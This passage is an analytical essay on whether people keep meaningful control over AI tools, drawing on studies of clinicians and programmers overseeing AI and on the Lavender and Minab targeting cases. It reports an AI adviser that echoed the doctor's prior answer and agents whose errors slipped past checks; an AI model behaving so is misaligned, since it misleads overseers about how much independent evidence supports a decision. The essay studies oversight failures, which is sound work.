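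The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and someone who expects a box to appear round every polyp may search less actively on a day without boxes. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, so their attention could recover. Pedersen and colleagues propose this explanation, in which the Polish doctors had picked up a temporary habit but still had their skill. The studies also used different measures. A doctor who had begun to overlook only tiny growths would look worse in the Polish figures but not in the Norwegian ones.

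The Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss either. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after the software was removed as before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate is 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. A fall in the odds of about a fifth would be consistent with both.

Training with AI might even help beginners afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with such software later performed better without it. But the comparison included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. All these studies concern the ability to spot something on a screen, so they don't test Schwarz's prediction about moral skill.

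### Checking the work of software agents

A software agent gives its supervisor finished work instead of a suggestion. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check such work. They asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could submit it. The researchers told them that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

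In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had an error that the checks did not catch. Participants fixed these silent errors in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Some had run only generic tests, and others had seen evidence of the error and misread it.

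People who fixed a silent error spent almost twice as long on the task as those who didn't, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. They also spent more of that time not typing, presumably reading and thinking. An employer who judged supervision by the amount of activity could therefore misjudge it. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes and heart rates but found no reliable sign of whether someone would catch the error.

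Everyone in this experiment used the agent, so the results cannot show whether they would have noticed more errors in code they had written themselves. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In that study, 54 computer science students built a website for a variation of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

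The agent's users finished faster and their websites met more of the requirements. But when Balepur and colleagues asked them what their own code contained and what it would do if someone changed it, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, which is conventionally considered a large difference. All the students then had to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not do much better. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

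The students did not know that anyone would test their understanding, so ignoring the details was a reasonable way to finish the task. Someone responsible for the code would have more reason to study it. Even so, the students had all the access they needed, since the agent showed each change for approval and summarised what it had done, and they still knew less about the result. They recognised this in a questionnaire, but most preferred the agent.

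Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from research of this kind that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Balepur and colleagues' results support part of this, since people who leave the writing to an agent understand less of what it writes. But to show that ability declines over time, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months. The colonoscopy studies did this, and their results conflict. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught more silent errors in the second half of the session than in the first.

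Laboratory tasks leave out some of what supervisors do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, finds that developers begin overseeing an agent while they are still configuring it and planning the work. A developer who limits which files the agent can access may prevent the worst errors before there is any code to check.

### Safeguards and what they cost

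Everett and colleagues' trial offers little support for the common proposal that people should record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Doctors who judged first scored 3 points lower overall than those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could easily be chance. They scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is probably not due to chance. They also took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631 for the other group, or 723 seconds when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

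But the AI in that trial was usually right, so being swayed by it was mostly an advantage. Judging first is meant to protect against the machine being wrong, and testing that protection would require giving doctors wrong advice both when they judge first and when they see the advice first. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants always judged first, and their judgements still drifted. Judging first can keep the AI's current answer from influencing the current decision, but it doesn't remove the influence of earlier answers.

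A warning about a particular recommendation may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

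That gain is worthwhile, but the trial cannot show which of the cues produced it. The errors were also easier to flag because the researchers had inserted them into one model's advice, so the other three had no reason to repeat them. When a chatbot makes its own mistake, perhaps because a disease is rare or the case description is misleading, the other models may make the same mistake, and the light would be green.

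Other safeguards, such as the "cognitive forcing functions" that Dissanayake and colleagues mention, encourage users to think more deliberately about a problem before or while they receive help. Their experiment contains a crude natural version, because a failed check showed participants that the agent could be wrong. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came immediately after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and only six people contributed to the lower figure, but they suggest that a warning keeps people alert only briefly. If so, designers would have to repeat the prompt often, and people may learn to click through it.

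Explanations have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve people found an agent's errors faster with a new interface for reviewing its work, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. A clear account of an agent's work may therefore make errors easier to find but wrong results more convincing. Among the students who used an agent in Balepur and colleagues' study, the six who asked it to explain the code understood the code no better than those who pasted in the task description. The nine who had translated the requirements into programming terms for the agent understood it best. These groups are too small to be more than suggestive, but the result is consistent with the idea that people learn more from working something out than from reading an explanation of it.

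The evidence on training is limited. All 44 doctors in the first Pakistani trial had taken the course on AI. Their 20 hours of training did not make them immune, but untrained doctors might have done worse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, experience with AI agents made no difference to how many silent errors people fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. This resembles the pattern among the radiology residents, and suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people better than familiarity with the tool.

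Feedback on real mistakes may help too. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent errors that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice could explain some of the rise, because the study had no comparison group without feedback. Confidence hardly changed, so participants got better at finding errors but not at knowing when they had missed one.

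### More than one tool

A missile operator depends on a radar, fusion software, a classifier and a ranking at once, and each uses the output of the one before. Most of these experiments examine a single adviser. None varies the number of tools while holding everything else constant, or changes how much one tool depends on another.

How much an operator can learn from agreement between tools depends on whether the tools make independent mistakes. Suppose a classifier and a separate checking program each miss one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error one time in a hundred. If they learned from the same data and have the same weaknesses, both may miss it one time in ten, and the operator will then see two reassuring signals instead of one.

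Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks come close to this situation, since participants had both an agent and a set of checks. Most of the errors remained when the checks missed the same thing as the agent, but participants readily saw that something was wrong when the checks failed. The comparison is imperfect because the failed checks came with a comment identifying the problem, and participants could not finish until the checks passed. It still shows that a pass gives little assurance to someone who does not know what the checks leave out.

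An AI adviser's answers can also depend on those of the person it advises. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first, and in 48 per cent when the doctor went first and the AI had access to the doctor's answer. A doctor might take that agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own answer. Asking people to judge first therefore has a further drawback unless the designer hides their judgement from the AI.

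Of the experiments here, the trial of the doctors' traffic light, which used three models, comes closest to testing several tools together. But the doctors without a traffic light had no second opinion, so the trial doesn't show whether three models were better than one, or whether it helped that they came from different families.

### Worse judgement and less control

Everyone in these experiments kept the final say. The doctors could ignore the chatbot, and the programmers could rewrite any line. When their results got worse, the cause was poorer judgement or attention, not less power over the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also separates understanding from influence, since a supervisor needs both to intervene. Experiments on automation bias test people's understanding without changing their influence.

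A tool can therefore change someone's judgement without causing a loss of control. In the dots experiment, the accurate and biased algorithms changed people's estimates by about the same amount, but the accurate one made people better at responding to what was on the screen and the biased one made them worse. On the tracking view, a change in judgement threatens control only if it makes people respond less well, and even then somebody else in the organisation may notice and correct it.

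Conversely, a crew might recognise an airliner immediately but be unable to stop the interceptor in time. Its judgement would be correct, and none of these experiments would detect the problem, because none of them removed a participant's ability to act.

Other features of the studies also call for caution in applying their results to weapons. The people in the recent studies were mostly doctors and students, many working on written cases or set exercises with nothing at stake. In several experiments, researchers planted errors in at least half of the tasks, whereas a good classifier is seldom wrong. People who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one, so they may miss a larger share of errors than these participants did. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in several of the trials, and the newer models' mistakes will be rarer and may be harder to spot.

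An army could test its own crews more directly. During exercises, it could mix a few false labels in with many true ones, at the pace of a real engagement, and record whether anyone noticed the false labels and whether there was still time to stop the launch. If crews don't notice, they need better information, training or displays. If they notice too late, those remedies will not help, and the army has to change how the system fires.

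## Whether a final say counts as control when the tools supply the evidence

A crew can refuse to fire, but the speed, label and score that might give it a reason to refuse all come from the system whose recommendation it is checking. A crew that misses a false label may have been careless, or it may have had no sign that the label was false.

Armed forces tend to stress the power to refuse. In March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran, DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Who Holds the Reins?*, a Stanford FSI essay on AI in warfare, focuses more on what those humans know. It describes oversight as plausible if people have their own inputs, but possibly illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. Both could be right, because a human's final decision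 may add little if it rests on the same inputs as the machine's recommendation.

### Two reviewers with the same power

An invented example illustrates how evidence can affect a reviewer's decisions. Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and assume for simplicity that reviewers never reject a sound one. A reviewer with separate evidence, such as a recent photograph that the system did not use, catches 40 of the 50 errors and lets 10 through. A reviewer who sees only the system's own account of each target catches 5, perhaps because a few of the accounts contradict themselves, and lets 45 through.

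Both reviewers can veto any recommendation. Without review, 5 per cent of the strikes would be mistaken. The reviewer who sees only the system's account reduces this to about 4.5 per cent, and the reviewer with separate evidence reduces it to about 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the first reviewer stops about five wrong ones. Somebody who rejected every tenth recommendation without reading it would stop about as many, but would also reject about 95 sound ones.

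An inspector who looked only at approval rates could easily miss the difference. The reviewer with separate evidence approves 96 per cent of recommendations and the other approves 99.5 per cent, while a perfect reviewer would approve 95 per cent. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is a rubber stamp. The inspector would also need separate evidence to check whether the recommendations each reviewer refused were actually wrong.

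### Three tools and one sensor

Another invented illustration puts a figure on the false comfort that agreeing tools can give. Three tools each classify 95 per cent of objects correctly, whether the objects are hostile or friendly, and a given object is as likely to be one as the other. All three tools classify it as hostile. A single such result makes the odds 19 to 1 that the object is hostile. If the tools make independent errors, each further result multiplies the odds by 19 again:

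19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859 to 1, or a probability of about 99.985 per cent.

But if all three tools repeat the reading of one sensor, the other two results add nothing, and the chance of a mistake stays at one in 20 instead of falling to one in 6,860. The operator's screen may look the same in both cases. Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true, and an operator who counts agreeing tools may be doing much the same.

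The assumption of even odds is also generous. Patriot crews in Iraq faced odds of about 1 to 4,000 that a missile was present. At those odds, agreement between three such independent tools would raise the probability of a missile to only about 63 per cent, and three copies of one reading would leave it below half a per cent. The Patriot's software was far more accurate than these imaginary tools, but its crews still needed to know how many separate observations supported a label to judge how much to trust it.

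Independent evidence can come through technology. A photograph reaches a reviewer through a camera, a data link and a screen, but it is still a good check on a radar classifier if the fault that caused the classifier's error would not have affected the photograph. Human reviewers add little if they all read the same file, because ten officers who consult one mistaken record will probably agree with one another.

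A person who reasons independently about the same data a program used can catch mistakes in the program's reasoning, but will seldom catch mistakes in the data. For example, an analyst who reviews the intercepted calls a program relied on may find that it drew a silly conclusion from them. But if the calls came from a phone that had changed hands, the analyst may draw the same wrong conclusion as the program.

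### Relying on colleagues and relying on classifiers

This standard may seem too strict. A general at headquarters relies on scouts, and a judge relies on witnesses. If relying on other people's evidence ruled out control, neither would control their decisions, and hardly anyone else would either.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles people to accept testimony, meaning what others tell them. David Hume held that people should believe witnesses only because, and only as far as, experience has shown that such reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought this too strict, since children could never learn anything if they had to check their parents' reliability first. He held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. He based this partly on a natural human tendency to tell the truth, which a classifier lacks. An operator's trust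 in a classifier therefore needs the kind of support Hume wanted, a record of how often its output has been right.

An operator may have better evidence of a classifier's reliability than of a colleague's. An operator who has worked with an analyst for two years may know that she is careful with night images and too confident about vehicles, but this is a rough impression from perhaps a few dozen cases. Testers can run a classifier on ten thousand images and count its mistakes. That count is better evidence, provided that the army still uses the version they tested and that the images resemble the ones they used.

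Motives are harder to compare. The operator may know that the analyst wants a promotion, or that her commander has been demanding more targets, and can discount her reports. A classifier won't distort its output to please a superior, but it also lacks the wish not to have caused a disaster, which keeps many colleagues honest and careful. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which another person can betray, from reliance, which can only be disappointed. In her sense, operators can rely on a classifier but cannot trust it. The classifier's manufacturer also wants to sell it, and the officer who lowered its threshold may have wanted a longer list. The operator who reads the label will rarely know about either motive.

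An operator can also ask a colleague how she knows. "I watched the building this morning" reports what she saw, while "it was in the file" repeats a record, and this is the difference that matters in the case of the three tools. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) makes a similar point about expert opinion. If someone would repeat a leader's views whether or not they were true, that person's agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe those views.

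Software with a language model can also answer questions about its sources, and the answer is useful if it leads to a document the operator can open. Otherwise, the operator only has more output from the same system. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, the international lawyers Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn that these models can present inaccurate information confidently, and that integrated displays make it hard to trace data to its source.

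A judge and a general both depend on testimony, but unlike many operators, each has some way to discover that a particular report is bad. The opposing lawyer can question a witness and call others, and the general can send out another scout.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn these considerations into a definition. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk, and identify four things a person must have to achieve it.

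**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button doesn't work or if the organisation ignores their objections by default.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. There may be much else the overseer does not know.

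**Self-control** is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues understand this as Fischer's guidance control. An overseer loses it when severely short of sleep, or when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. A split-second decision can still be self-controlled.

To have **fitting intentions** for the role, the overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who supervises an admissions system could have the other three in full and use them to reject good candidates.

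Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Each condition comes in degrees, and they deliberately leave open how much is enough, because a factory robot and a missile battery need different standards. By their definition, the reviewer who lets 45 mistakes through has ample causal power but poor epistemic access.

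Read strictly, the definition links control to responsibility in a way that implies that someone who lacked sufficient knowledge of a danger was not responsible for failing to prevent the harm, even if they could easily have learned about it and didn't bother. Sterz and colleagues could answer, in the spirit of the tracing condition, that the person was responsible for the earlier failure to find out. An inquiry would then have to apply the four conditions to earlier decisions as well as to the final approval.

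The conditions also affect one another. Time pressure can deprive overseers of knowledge and, in extreme cases, of the chance to press the button. An overseer who must write a report after every refusal may let a doubtful recommendation pass. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than people who had a choice. These findings concern how people felt, and a reviewer with poor evidence may well feel fully informed.

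Overseers need time to consult the evidence they are given. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers. They had the students' answers and a sample solution, so they could judge each grade for themselves. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to know where the AI was weak so they could start there. Faas and colleagues conclude that interfaces should also keep overseers motivated, since people who find the work pointless are unlikely to keep doing it carefully.

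### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and were then allowed to use its lists widely. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

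The military disputed this in a statement to The Guardian. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) similarly classifies Lavender and another Israeli system, Gospel, as decision-support systems, not weapons.

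Both sides agree that a person could refuse a target, but they disagree about how much that person could know about the target. According to the officers, the reviewer used separate evidence only to check the target's sex. This would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake. It would not catch the mistake if the target was a male civil defence worker whose pattern of calls resembled a militant's, or a man using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, and the officers reported mistakes of both kinds.

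If analysts followed the directives as the military described them, their position was much better, though how much better depends on what "independently" meant in practice. An analyst who reread the intelligence that had gone into the database could have caught a careless inference, but would have needed another source to find out that a phone had a new owner. The directives do not show that analysts carried out independent examinations, and the accounts of six officers cannot establish what happened in every unit. Records of which sources each analyst opened, and for how long, would be better evidence than the directives or the officers' accounts.

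The other two conditions are harder to judge from outside. Some of the officers described constant pressure to produce more targets. That pressure would give reviewers the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues discuss, because someone who has to both supply and check targets has a reason to check lightly. The officers also said that commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The military rejected this and said that it assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. If the officers were right, the people who set that number are the ones whose intentions most need examining.

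### The school in Minab

The American strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 relied on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Project Maven that Schwarz discusses. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer praised it for replacing "eight or nine systems" with one display. Commanders can click on the display to choose a target and a way to attack it. The language model Claude helped planners sort information and set priorities. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days.

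Those totals do not measure how long anyone spent on a decision, because many teams work in parallel and American analysts had compiled much of the target list over decades. The single display is a more definite concern. A commander who consults eight systems separately can see when one conflicts with the others. Once the software has merged them, the commander may be unable to tell whether a target is based on eight observations or on one old entry that every system has copied.

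On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey put the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had for years shown a playground, as well as walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the military area. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

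Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that military lawyers normally scrutinise the list of targets, and reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. Had anyone identified the school, they would have removed it. But reviewers with outdated information who did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. They had the power to save the school but lacked the knowledge that would have led them to use it. If the lawyers, planners and reviewers all started from the same entry, their agreement added about as little evidence as three tools repeating one sensor's reading.

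The entry was a kind of testimony from an analyst who had once correctly judged the site to be military, and people went on accepting that judgement long after it had stopped being true. Anyone able to ask the analyst would probably have learned how old the observation was. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who alleges that staff repeatedly warned senior personnel about such records. Internal rules required developed targets to be reviewed every three to five years, but some files had gone much longer without a review.

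How much AI contributed is still in dispute. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the list, and he thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argue that it turned old errors into targets faster and left fewer chances to catch them. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Chennamkulath, citing Bloomberg, says officials familiar with the inquiry described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus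 believes that a person made the final decision.

Who or what proposed the site affects the reviewers' control less than one might expect. A reviewer who sees only the old classification knows equally little about the target whether a program or a colleague proposed it. AI makes a difference if it leaves reviewers less time to check, or if its recommendation makes an old entry look recently confirmed.

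Nobody outside the inquiry knows enough about the individual reviewers to judge their self-control or intentions. Their superiors' priorities are a little clearer. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Such a map could have served as separate evidence. In late May, nearly three months after the strike, Cooper sent his commanders a memo stressing their duty to protect civilian life (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). A memo may strengthen people's intentions, but even well-meaning reviewers could have approved this target.

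Central Command has also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Using one AI system to check another can help if the second system draws on independent evidence. A program that compared every entry with current satellite images might well have found the playground, but checking the entry only against records derived from it would have missed the error, because they all matched.

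### How the five positions judge these cases

Schwarz's pessimism closely fits the officers' account of Gaza. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list, and calls that a decision, is the displaced operator she describes. Her pessimism fits Minab less well, because her best argument depends on opaque models that change too often for anyone to learn their faults. The fatal entry in Minab was a plain statement that had not been updated often enough. She could still argue, as Woodcock and Dorsey do, that fast systems leave people to approve targets when they should be questioning the intelligence.

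On the tracking view, Minab is a clear failure of control. The commanders' reasons for sparing schools had no effect on this target because the people who could have taken it off the target list never learned that it was a school. Someone may still be responsible, since the senior personnel who allegedly tolerated outdated records could have understood the danger. In Gaza, by contrast, if commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and chose to proceed, the system may have tracked their reasons quite faithfully. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would then have grounds to say that the system was under human control and that the commanders must answer for it. Veluwenkamp, who wants systems to track the reasons people ought to have, could deny that it was under human control and still blame the commanders.

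Otto's notebook is a fair comparison for the Minab database. The Museum of Modern Art moved temporarily to Queens in 2002, and if Otto had not heard, he would have gone to 53rd Street as usual. He would have been in control of his walk but wrong about where the museum was. A defender of the extended mind can likewise say that the reviewers made their own decision, even though it rested on a false belief stored outside their heads. But if the database was part of their reasoning, they could not also serve as an independent check on it.

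Theorists who attribute agency to people and technologies jointly would reject the question of whether a human or an AI was to blame. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly write that people and AI systems produce outcomes together. Under Soltanzadeh's theory, the database and whoever maintained it may have influenced the choice of target more than the person who approved it. This draws attention to a neglected part of the system, but it does not settle who should have linked the 2019 note to the target list.

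Minab is the easiest case for defenders of control through design and organisation. The school was foreseeable, and somebody in the organisation had already noticed it. Regular reviews of old entries, or a link between two pieces of software, might have given the reviewers the information they needed. In Gaza, these defenders would look first at the decision to accept the lists after one sample check, and at whether anyone repeated the check as the war went on.

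The five views would still disagree if reviewers had better evidence. Suppose an army gives every reviewer a fresh photograph and enough time to study it, and they catch four out of five mistakes. Under the tracking and design views, this could count as meaningful control if somebody has knowingly accepted responsibility for the remaining mistakes. Under the extended-mind view, there could now be two judgements where there had been one. Schwarz would still ask whether a person who approves hundreds of names from a list experiences any of them as a moral choice. A strict believer in hybrid agency would say that the combination of reviewer and tools had improved, but that the reviewer still did not control it.

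If a system were wrong once in 10,000 recommendations and its reviewers saw only its own account, their final say would be almost worthless as a check. Someone who thinks control is exercised through testing and deployment could accept that, and might remove the reviewers altogether. But anyone who thinks a person must weigh the reasons for each killing would have to object, however accurate the system was.
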